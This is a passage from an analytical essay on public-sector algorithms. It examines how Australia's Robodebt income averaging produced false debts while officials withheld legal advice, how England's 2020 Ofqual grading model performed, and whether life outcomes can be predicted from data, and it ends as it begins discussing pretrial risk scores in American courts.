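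Someone who earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income, owes nothing. Averaging spreads her earnings across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. If, for simplicity, the benefit were A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The software would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,850 in total, and a 10 per cent penalty would bring the bill to A$6,435.

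The averaging errors in her case do not cancel out. Averaging understates her income for the half of the year when she was working, but she drew no benefit then, so there is nothing to credit to her. For someone who stays on benefit all year with uneven earnings, averaging can overstate or understate the debt and may miss a real overpayment.

The department often averaged income over the employment dates the employer had given instead of the whole year. That would have cleared the woman in the example if her employer had entered the exact dates. It would not have helped a casual worker who stayed on an employer's books all year but worked irregular shifts. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who reported to the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were also at risk because the academic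 and tax years do not coincide. He says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Averaging was therefore least accurate for the recipients who took such work.

Human Services had used averaging for decades, but rarely, and usually when the recipient agreed that the figure matched their real income. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection of passages from the inquiry's report by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the recipient and, if necessary, require information from the employer. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the tax office's figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier.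 If they did not, the software averaged their income. The department could then take the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or use debt collectors.

### The forecast and the pilot

At a Senate hearing in June 2015, a senator asked Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of Human Services and so its most senior official, for the cost-benefit analysis behind the scheme. The written reply, the Department of Human Services' *Answer to Question on Notice* (2015), contains the forecast. Officials had found about 1,080,000 discrepancies over three tax years, involving more than 866,000 people. From a sample, they expected 85 per cent of the discrepancies to lead to a debt, at an average of about A$1,440. The reply gives no total, but the figures imply one:

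1,080,000 × 0.85 × A$1,440 ≈ A$1.32 billion.

The sample was a weak point. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each of those years, and the Royal Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the real overpayments. If staff had picked the most promising cases first, the remaining million would contain fewer and smaller debts.

The reply to the Senate added that a pilot had since "confirmed the assumptions that underpin the savings". According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), staff ran the pilot in May and June 2015 to test how well the process worked, first on 1,000 people and then on 1,600. They ran it by hand because the online system was not ready. About 60 per cent did not respond, a far higher share than the budget had assumed. This is hard to reconcile with the reply to the Senate.

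Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, wrote in May that people who did not make contact were presumably "satisfied with the information in the letter", according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems*. At the Royal Commission's hearings he accepted that some of them might never have received the letter. Holmes put to him the "cynical view" that the department went ahead because it could raise a debt when people did not respond. Ryman replied that the department had wanted people to respond.

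The Royal Commission called the pilot's results alarming. At full scale, 60 per cent of reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. The pilot therefore exposed the flaw, but only to someone who asked whether the debts were real. Officials could not tell this by counting finished reviews and the debts they produced. When people who don't respond are given a debt based on averaged income, a large share of reviews will end in a debt even if many of those people owe nothing.

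The same circular measure misled people after the launch. Human Services announced that about 80 per cent of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, close to the forecast of 85 per cent. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, but that figure was too low because the 80 per cent also included people whose debts came from averaging.

Human Services had run a better test in 2014, when it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out manually. Just over 95 per cent differed. That figure does not show how large the differences were or whether the averaged debts were too high or too low, and it would include discrepancies of a few dollars. It was still reason enough to measure the errors properly before using the method on hundreds of thousands of people. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal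 commission final report* that an assistant director, Tenille Collins, had reservations that year about putting the proposal forward without testing.

Officials drafted a brief for Campbell about the pilot, but the November 2015 email stopped it. The Royal Commission could not establish why. Campbell may have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or staff may have been afraid to give her bad news.

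### What the scheme cost

*Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024) reports that Human Services raised debts against 433,000 people, about 2 per cent of Australian adults. The government eventually promised to refund A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off claimed debts of A$1.751 billion. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, puts these totals at A$752 million and A$1.73 billion. The refunds and write-offs appear to overlap, because many people had already paid part of the debts that the government cancelled, so adding the two sums would probably count some money twice.

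The cancelled debts came to more than the A$1.32 billion the forecast implied, though the comparison is rough because the government later extended the scheme from three tax years to eight. Anyone who judged Robodebt by the debts it raised could have thought it was going well, and during 2016 senior managers told the minister of unprecedented numbers of reviews and large savings.

The scheme saved much less than projected. The brief that sought the minister's approval in February 2015 linked averaging to 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the projection for the whole package of measures at A$1.5 billion over five years. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister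 Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten, then a minister, read out the Royal Commission's estimates that the government spent A$971 million on running, suspending and winding back the scheme, for a net cost of A$565 million. The difference implies savings of about A$406 million, or 42 cents for each dollar spent.

The Royal Commission blamed the shortfall partly on overestimates of the number of debts and their average size. Human Services also underestimated how much staff time the scheme would need. It had expected most reviews to take place online with little or no staff time, but the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries.

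The Royal Commission knew of several people who died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. By July 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two such deaths in which the family had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a full review of it.

### Where the legal advice went

Compliance officials in the Department of Human Services first proposed the scheme in an internal memo in June 2014, and wrote that the law did not prevent it. They had misread a section of the Act that permits averaging income only in specific circumstances. The Department of Social Services objected when it heard the idea in October. One of its lawyers advised that a debt based on averaging annual income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

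On 16 January 2015 a Social Services official emailed Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, to advise strongly against the proposal. Wilson agreed years later that this advice was unequivocal. Social Services then sent Human Services a list of its objections. Mark Withnell, the general manager for business integrity, passed the list to two colleagues with the words "DO NOT FORWARD". The compliance officials drafted a response, which they and Withnell later accepted did not answer the legal advice. On 23 January Human Services sent back a new draft of the minister's brief. Withnell had removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", and the reference to a change in the law.

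The final brief mentioned legislative change but did not make clear that averaging was the reason for it. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February. Over the next few weeks, officials turned the brief into a budget proposal and again removed the mention of averaging. The Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the version that reached it on 25 March, which stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

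The advice disappeared as one document replaced another, although nobody in those months had refuted or overruled it. Ministers with no other knowledge of the scheme had no reason to ask about the advice. The Royal Commission accepted that Marise Payne, the human services minister at the time, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal.

A tribunal ruling might have made the legal problem public. In June 2016 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, upheld one averaged debt as reasonable in the absence of better information. The recipient appealed the A$2,495 debt to the tribunal's second tier. That November the department's lawyers advised waiving all of it, noting that the case would cost more to defend than the debt was worth and that it might raise the issue of the averaging process.

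In January 2017, when the press was attacking the scheme, Barry Jackson was acting secretary of Human Services while Campbell was on leave. His background was in property and procurement. Colleagues told him that the department had always averaged income, and he asked whether the legislation authorised this or only the guidelines did. Human Services had never obtained legal advice on the scheme's use of averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had officers stop work on answering Jackson's question because she was concerned that the answer might reveal to the Ombudsman that the scheme was unlawful. The anti-corruption investigation later cleared her of corrupt conduct.

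### The Ombudsman's 2017 review

Complaints about Centrelink debts and data matching almost tripled in December 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that senior Social Services officials did not mention the 2014 legal advice when they met the Ombudsman's investigators on 16 January.

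In February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it held. The department sent the 2014 advice and new advice that a lawyer had written under pressure after the investigation began. The Royal Commission later considered the new advice wrong. In a covering explanation, the department falsely claimed that Human Services had changed its proposal in response to the earlier concerns, so the scheme no longer needed new legislation. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating in line with legislative and policy requirements.

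The review led to changes in how the department dealt with people. According to a legal blog, barnoldlaw (2021), the review's recommendations included expanding the scheme only in stages, and a follow-up in April 2019 found significant progress. The follow-up also recommended clearer messages to people about the use of averaged income. By then the department had been averaging incomes on a large scale for almost four years.

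The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The New Daily (2019) reported that on 19 November Human Services' successor told staff by email that it would no longer raise a debt on averaged tax data alone. Critics had publicly explained the fault by early 2017, but about four in five reviews came after that. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records 220,439 reviews under the online scheme before 2017 and 928,751 under its two later versions.

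### Two inquiries, six people

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal body, in a confidential chapter of its report. The anti-corruption commission decided in April 2024 to take no action. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a declared conflict of interest, and an independent delegate reopened the referrals. A deputy commissioner heard evidence in private over 35 days in 2025 and published the findings in March 2026.

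| Person and post | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Acted deliberately to mislead Cabinet in 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
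| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knew that the proposal would mislead Cabinet; halted work on legal advice; told consultants not to deliver a written report | No corrupt conduct |
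| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry; gave untrue evidence that officials had called averaging an established practice | No corrupt conduct |

The verdicts differ partly because the two bodies asked different questions. The Royal Commission examined the whole scheme, whereas the National Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide whether particular acts met a legal definition of serious corrupt conduct. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. The confidential chapter only raised for consideration whether Morrison had known that the proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided finding out.

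The two bodies asked different questions, but that does not fully explain their different findings. The delegate who reopened the case had determined that all six referrals alleged conduct within the definition. The two bodies must therefore disagree about some of the four people the second one cleared, either on the facts or on how the definition applies. Their findings on Withnell also differ, since one found that he misled Cabinet and the other that he misled officials in the neighbouring department.

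The anti-corruption commission referred nobody to prosecutors. It judged that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court could not hear key admissions that witnesses had made to the commission's investigators.

### Which theory explains it

Robodebt's failure had very little to do with complexity. The faulty step was a division that anyone could check by hand, and it produced the false debts without any unusual combination of events. Automation increased the harm, for example when software generated most of the notices used to seize people's tax refunds, but it did not make the harm harder to foresee.

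Hayek's account fits the individual files. Only the recipient and the employer knew what the recipient had earned in a given fortnight three years earlier, and under the old procedure officials asked them. Robodebt replaced most of these inquiries with an assumption. The account fits the scheme as a whole less well, because head office held the most damaging evidence, including the 95 per cent comparison, the pilot's response rate and the legal advice.

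Front-line staff saw the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. That same month, a whistleblower reported that the system sometimes counted the same income twice because it misidentified employers, and that staff could not check its results against evidence people had already supplied. The department told the press that the whistleblower's claims were incorrect, but it later added a manual check.

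Scott's idea of legibility helps to explain why averaging looked reasonable to officials who meant no harm. The annual tax record was official, complete and easy for a computer to read, so officials treated it as the truth about someone's income and expected recipients to explain any reports that differed from it. As the theory predicts, the errors fell mainly on people whose earnings varied during the year.

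Some of the other officials behaved as Simon's bounded rationality describes. One witness told the Royal Commission that, as a service delivery agency, "we don't generally look behind how that decision was made", according to Public Spectrum's *Robodebt scheme not reviewed due to ‘stretched resources’*. Officials also made one of the errors on Merton's list when they defended averaging as something the department had always done. Averaging had worked when a caseworker used it occasionally with the recipient's agreement, but those conditions no longer held.

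But the evidence is strongest for Merton's "immediate interest". The Royal Commission described a powerful drive for savings, a minister who had publicly promised them, and a perceived need to "just get it done". The start date of 1 July 2015 came only days after the pilot. Scott Britton, a national manager in the compliance branch, later testified that the online system was not ready when it went live in 2016, with many faults from the pilot remaining. Strategic ignorance also played some part, since the Royal Commission concluded that Wilson "refrained from enquiring too closely" into how the scheme would work without averaging.

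These theories of limited knowledge don't cover officials who have the information and intentionally mislead the people who need it. Even the narrower of the two inquiries found that officials did this twice, once before Cabinet approved the scheme and once when an outside investigator might have stopped it.

The scheme's failure was probably harder to foresee than it seems in hindsight for people outside the two departments, and for many inside them. A tribunal member had accepted averaging, and from April 2017 anyone in government could point to the Ombudsman's report in its defence. That excuse is much weaker for officials who had read the 2014 advice or knew what the Ombudsman's investigators had not seen. The only thing officials could not easily have worked out without a trial was how many people would fail to reply, and they learned that from the pilot before the scheme began.

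### What the Royal Commission recommended

Four of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal directly with forecasts and automated decisions.

| Recommendation | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 15.5 | The two departments record the basis for the assumptions in any budget measure on compliance, including the sources of their data |
| 15.6 | They give those records to the Department of Finance, so that it can test the assumptions |
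| 17.1 | The government considers a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts |
| 17.2 | The government considers a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and usability |

In November 2023 the government accepted all the Royal Commission's recommendations, either outright or in principle. It refused to act on a closing observation that Parliament should end the special exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. It accepted recommendations 15.5 and 15.6 outright and promised to document assumptions and data sources. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission said the government had since implemented the recommendations on the budget process, and gave this as a reason for making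 no recommendations of its own. The government also committed in 2023 to a comprehensive legal framework for automated decisions, consistent with the Royal Commission's principles.

In 2015, a document showing that 85 per cent of sampled discrepancies led to a debt would have looked reassuring. The budget rules would have helped only if Finance had asked how staff calculated those debts, and whether checking the payslips for the same files produced the same results.

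Publishing the business rules would probably have done more, because outsiders could understand this algorithm on sight. In January 2017 the journalist Peter Martin explained in the *Sydney Morning Herald* how dividing annual pay by 26 overstated people's income while they were on benefit. The prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, forwarded the article to Tudge, who replied that it was wrong to say the department simply spread the income across 26 fortnights. An adviser had told Tudge that morning that the tax office supplied figures for every fortnight.

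An auditing body would face the same difficulty as the Ombudsman, who depended on the departments for documents. The Royal Commission therefore also proposed a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman's investigations. An auditor with access to the files could rely less on officials' help, because it could obtain the payslips for a few hundred averaged debts and recalculate the debts, as Human Services did in its manual comparison in 2014.

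## England's 2020 exam grades: predictable totals, unpredictable individual results

Ofqual, the regulator of school exams in England, was far more open about its errors than the Australian officials behind Robodebt. In August 2020 it used a statistical model to grade students after ministers had cancelled their exams. On results day it published *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report that gave the model's test accuracy in 55 A-level subjects. Readers could work out from the mathematics figures that about four in ten students in that subject would probably get a different grade from the one they would have earned in an exam.

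Students in England take A levels at about 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and most university offers depend on them. GCSEs are the exams students take at about 16.

### What ministers wanted to hold steady

The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the summer's exams on 18 March because of Covid-19, and the government promised students grades that reflected their work. On 31 March he formally directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to apply a common standard across schools and to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, later told MPs that Ofqual would have preferred to hold exams with social distancing.

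Teachers ranked their students in each subject and supplied a grade for each, meant to be the one the student would most likely have received in the exam. Using those grades directly would have broken the second condition, because the share of A-level entries with an A or better would have risen from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 37.7 per cent. The previous year's change had been about one percentage point.

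This could happen even if teachers were honest. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Suppose ten students each have an even chance of a B or a C. A teacher can justify a B for any one of them, but ten Bs is twice as many as the exam would be expected to produce.

Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their students more than the grades they estimated. In past studies, teachers' estimates had correlated with actual grades at between 0.76 and 0.85, so teachers were fairly good at ranking students even when their estimates were too high. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but used statistics to set the overall level of grades.

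### How the model graded a class

Ofqual compared 11 versions of the model and chose one that started from each school's own record. For every subject and grade, it calculated

P = c + r × (q − p).

Each symbol is a share of students, and Ofqual illustrated the calculation with a class of 35. These are its figures for grade B:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Share of the school's students in 2017–19 who got a B or better in the subject | 42.7% |
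| q | Share of this year's class who would get a B or better if they did as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results | 43.7% |
| p | The same prediction for the school's 2017–19 students | 38.3% |
| r | Share of students whose earlier results Ofqual could trace, taking the lower of the past and present figures | 0.89 |
| P | Share of this year's class who will get a B or better | 47.5% |

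The difference between q and p measures how much stronger this year's class is than its predecessors. Here the difference is 5.4 points, which r reduces to 4.8 because four of the 35 students had no usable GCSE record. Adding 4.8 to 42.7 gives 47.5 per cent of the class, or 16.6 students, which rounds to 17.

The exam boards then filled the places from the top of the teachers' ranking. In this class the first three students got an A*, the next five an A, nine a B, eleven a C, four a D and two an E. The student ranked 35th failed. A final national adjustment could still change the grades of students close to a boundary, so that the totals in each subject matched a national prediction.

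The formula does not include the teachers' grades. If a teacher thought that all 35 students would pass, that opinion had no effect on the student at the bottom, because the school's record implied one fail. Students at the top could be affected in the same way. Suppose nobody at a school had earned an A* in physics for three years, and this year's 20 students were slightly stronger, raising the predicted A* share from zero to 1%. That is a fifth of a student, so even the best physicist in the school's history would get an A unless the national step lowered the A* boundary far enough.

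Scott's idea of legibility applies here, since the model used a school's past grades but could not identify an exceptional student. Teachers knew who such students were, but the form gave them no way to report how far the top-ranked student was ahead of the second.

### The exception for small classes

No statistical model can say much about a class of four, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size by a kind of average, the harmonic mean, which stays low if either the present class or the past record is small:

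H = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m),

where n is the number of students this year and m the number in the historical data. If H was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Above 15, the formula alone set the distribution. In between, the exam boards blended the two, and the weight on the teachers' grades was (15 − H)/10. A class of eight with 24 predecessors has an H of 12, so teachers' grades counted for 30 per cent.

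Teachers' grades were generous, so letting them stand for small groups favoured the students in those groups. In Latin, 72 per cent of the schools and colleges that entered students had few enough for the teachers' grades to stand, and the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction. In mathematics, only 9 per cent had so few students, and the share was 0.4 points higher than predicted.

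Ofqual had expected something like this. It could have cancelled the effect by marking down everyone in larger classes, but decided that this would unfairly harm them. In its simulation, which assumed that teachers would overestimate 30 per cent of grades, the effect raised the share of A grades or better by 0.9 percentage points. The actual share rose by 2.4 points from 2019, partly because of other choices that favoured students, such as assuming that everyone would have taken every paper.

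Private schools appeared to gain most:

| Type of school or college | A or better, 2019 | A or better, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

These Ofqual figures do not separate the effect of the small-class rule from the effect of changes in who took the exams. They also look different when expressed as percentage increases. The number of top grades per student rose by about 11 per cent at private schools and 10 per cent at comprehensives, but by only 1.5 per cent at the colleges, which tend to teach A levels in large groups. The colleges have the strongest case that the rule disadvantaged them.

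### What the tests measured

The 2020 exams never took place, so Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results from earlier years and comparing its grades with the real ones.

| A-level subject | Students in the test | Exactly right | Right or one grade out |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
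| Physics | 36,025 | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| German | 2,857 | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

In mathematics alone, about 33,000 students would have received the wrong grade, and about 3,300 of them would have been at least two grades out. In its executive summary, Ofqual emphasised a more flattering measure, the share of students for whom the model was within one grade, even though a one-grade error can lose a student a university place. That share was above 90 per cent in 51 of 55 subjects, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries.

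The test was also easier than the real task because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their marks in the same exams whose grades the model was meant to predict. The percentages in the table therefore show how accurate the model would be if every teacher put every student in the right order. But the test also left out the special treatment of small classes, so it probably understated accuracy in subjects such as Italian.

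Ofqual's main defence was that ordinary exams are unreliable too. Two competent examiners can give the same script different marks, and the regulator argued that the model's accuracy fell within a similar range to the chance that a student gets the grade a senior examiner would have given. The two ranges overlap, but the same subject can fall at different points in each. Ofqual's 2018 study of marking, *Marking Consistency Metrics*, put that chance at about 96 per cent in mathematics, whereas the model's accuracy in the subject was 61 per cent. The model compared best with marking in essay subjects such as history, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because the test took its ranking of students from the same marks.

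Ofqual also tested for unfairness by checking whether errors were larger at schools with more poor students, more girls or more students from particular ethnic groups, and found only small effects. This is useful evidence against group bias, but it doesn't rule out serious errors for individual students. If one student's result is two grades too low and a classmate's is two grades too high, the errors cancel out in their group's average.

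### Who warned, and of what

The Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two of its fellows as advisers in April 2020. They did not join the technical panel because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society thought too restrictive. In its July report, *Getting the Grades They've Earned*, the House of Commons Education Committee warned that the system could harm disadvantaged students and asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately. Newspapers reported that Jon Coles, a former senior education department official who ran a large group of schools, had told Williamson in July that the grades would be at best about 75 per cent accurate. Ofqual officials later told MPs that they had warned the government before results day about the risk to very able students at schools with weak records.

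Huy Duong, the father of an A-level student, made the most accurate forecast. Using published figures, he predicted that 39 per cent of grades would be lower than the teachers' estimates, and *The Guardian* reported this a week before the results. The actual figure was 39.1 per cent, though Duong could not have predicted which students would receive the lower grades.

On 4 August, Scotland's exam authority issued grades from a different model from England's, which had lowered about a quarter of teachers' estimates. After a week of protest, the Scottish government restored the teachers' grades on 11 August, two days before results day in England.

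Ofqual had reasons for not publishing the full method until then. According to *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, regulators were short of time, did not want to worry students, and feared that schools would change their grades if they knew how the model worked. The last fear was reasonable in the spring, but schools had submitted their grades by early June, so it does not explain why the full method was still unpublished in July.

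### Four days in August

On 13 August students learned that the model had set about 281,000 of 718,276 A-level grades below their teachers' estimates. It had lowered about 25,000 of those by two grades or more, and raised only 2.2 per cent of all grades. Many of the reductions were probably correct, given how generous the estimates were. But a student whose reduction was wrong could show this only by appealing or by sitting an exam in the autumn, after universities had filled their places.

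Students protested, and newspapers found many cases like the gifted physicist's. The government gave way and, according to its guidance *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020), decided on 17 August to use teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. At least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were therefore an A or better, one and a half times the share in 2019, so ministers had abandoned the total they had asked Ofqual to protect.

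The new grades also had errors, which nobody had measured in advance. Some schools had submitted cautious estimates, a few because they had tried to match their past results. Students at the cautious schools now competed for university places with students whose schools had estimated more generously, an inequality that standardisation was supposed to remove.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's review found that regulators in all four UK nations had acted with integrity but failed to win public confidence. Its main technical criticism concerned individual grades. The office thought that the regulators had placed too little emphasis on uncertainty while expecting models to predict a single grade for each person in each course, maintain national standards and avoid disadvantaging any group. Before release, staff had examined outputs mostly in aggregate, and few people had looked at individual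 results. It was predictable that some of the models' grades would be far from the teachers' grades, and the office thought that regulators should have explored those cases.

Such a search would have taken little effort. A query for every A-level result that the model had lowered by three or more grades would have returned about 1,400, few enough for staff to read. It would have found the worst cases, but staff could not have distinguished the far larger number of students whose results were one grade out from those whose teachers had been too generous.

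When Covid-19 stopped exams again in 2021, Williamson said, "we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms." That year's plan had no statistical adjustment, and the Royal Statistical Society warned in *RSS calls for more clarity on 2021 exam grade plans* (2021) that the plan put quality control at risk.

### Why a total is easier to forecast than a person

Suppose each student independently has a one-in-four chance of an A or better. The share who get one will typically differ from 25 per cent by

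√(0.25 × 0.75 / n),

where n is the number of students. Across the 718,276 A-level entries of 2020, that comes to 0.05 of a percentage point. In a class of 35 it is about seven points, or two to three students. For one student the forecast of 25 per cent is never right, because she either gets an A or does not.

Real students' results are not independent, because students share teachers and exam papers. This is why the national figure moved by a whole point between 2018 and 2019. Individual luck still mostly cancels out across a country, but it only partly cancels out in a class and does not cancel out at all for one person. Ofqual saw this partial cancelling in its tests on GCSE English, where schools' real results changed more from one year to the next than the model's predictions did.

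Ofqual set the grade boundaries to produce the national total, so in one sense the total was not a forecast. Randomly shuffling every teacher's ranking would have left the distribution of grades in the larger classes almost the same but given most students the wrong grade. A match between the predicted and actual totals is therefore no evidence that the individual grades are right. Officials who want that evidence have to compare predictions with outcomes person by person, as Ofqual did, and then ask whether they would accept the error rate if they had to explain it to the people affected.

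### Can richer data predict individual lives?

Ofqual's model used very little information about each student, so an obvious response is to collect more. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg, Alexander Kindel and colleagues, reports the best-known test of that idea, the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers had followed several thousand American children born around 2000, interviewing their families and testing the children. The organisers gave teams 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the household could afford basics such as food and rent.

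The organisers gave out the true outcomes for half the families, so that teams could train their models, and scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back. Their measure was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and guessing the average gives an R² of about 0. Among the 160 teams that made valid submissions, the best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89. The best machine-learning models were only slightly more accurate than a simple regression with four variables that a sociologist had chosen. Different teams mostly made errors on the same families.

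The Fragile Families results are not directly comparable with exam grades, because the teams were predicting outcomes six years ahead, while teachers in England had usually taught their students for most of a two-year course. A correlation of about 0.8 between teachers' estimates and grades corresponds, very roughly, to an R² of 0.64, so teachers knew far more about their students' results than any of the 160 teams knew about the outcomes they were predicting. This supports Hayek's view of local knowledge and counts against the idea that nobody can predict an individual result.

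The challenge is also dated, since teams submitted their entries in 2017, and its sample of 4,242 families is small for machine learning. Lundberg and colleagues returned to the question in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), after interviewing 40 of the families at length. They divided the error into two parts. Learning error arises when a model misses a pattern in the data, and more cases or better methods can reduce it. Irreducible error comes from what the data leave out, such as an event after the last survey or a helpful neighbour nobody asked about. The interviews revealed sources of both, but a stronger model trained on the same variables can reduce only learning error.

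Later projects have used far larger datasets. Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on health and employment records from the whole of Denmark (*Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, 2024). It correctly predicted whether people would die within four years about 78 per cent of the time, in a test sample of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died. This was better than earlier methods, but deaths at those ages are rare in ordinary populations. Suppose 2 per cent of 100,000 people die, and the model is right for 78 per cent of those who die and 78 per cent of those who survive. It will flag 1,560 people who die and 21,560 who survive, so only one flagged person in 15 will die. An insurer could still make good use of the forecast for the flagged group.

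In PreFer, a Dutch challenge that Elizaveta Sivak and colleagues described in 2024, teams tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They could use a detailed survey of a few thousand people and government registers covering the whole population. The design addresses a question that Fragile Families left open, which is whether predictions are limited more by having data on too few people or by having too little information about each person.

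Some decisions do not need a prediction about each person. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe studied an early-warning system for school dropouts. The system accurately ranked students by risk, but they could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation rates. They also found that the state could direct help about as efficiently by choosing schools and districts with high dropout rates, without scoring individual students. Ofqual did not have this option, because universities admit students individually and need a grade for each.

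## Risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia courts: how judges changed the result

Ofqual's model determined most students' grades directly, whereas in American courts a risk score goes to a judge, who may follow it or ignore it. The score ranks defendants by how likely they are to miss a court date or commit another crime. Officials who introduce risk scores therefore have to predict both what defendants will do and how judges will use the scores, but the best-known evidence for them covered only defendants' behavior.

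### A simulation without judges

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on several hundred thousand New York City cases to rank defendants by risk. When they simulated jailing defendants in the order of that ranking, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with the same share of defendants in jail, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. "Crime" here meant failing to return to court, the only risk that New York law then let judges consider. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency, presented the study to a broad audience in a digest of the same title.

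The hard part was estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released. Court records show whether released defendants came back to court, but a jailed defendant has no chance to miss a hearing. Estimating his behavior from that of released defendants with the same record fails if the judge jailed him because of something the record omits, such as a threat he made in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to pick out the ten with the highest predicted risk, as if those ten had been jailed. Because they know how all 90 behaved, they can count how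 many of the remaining 80 missed court and compare that total with the strict judge's.

This works only when following the model would jail more people than the lenient judge did. To estimate the effect across the whole city, the researchers also had to simulate releasing people judges had jailed. For that they did rely on released defendants with similar records, and they checked how the gains would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

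The simulation was carefully done, and it is evidence that the model could rank defendants better than New York's judges did. But it assumed the city would follow the ranking, when legislatures almost always leave the final decision to the judge.

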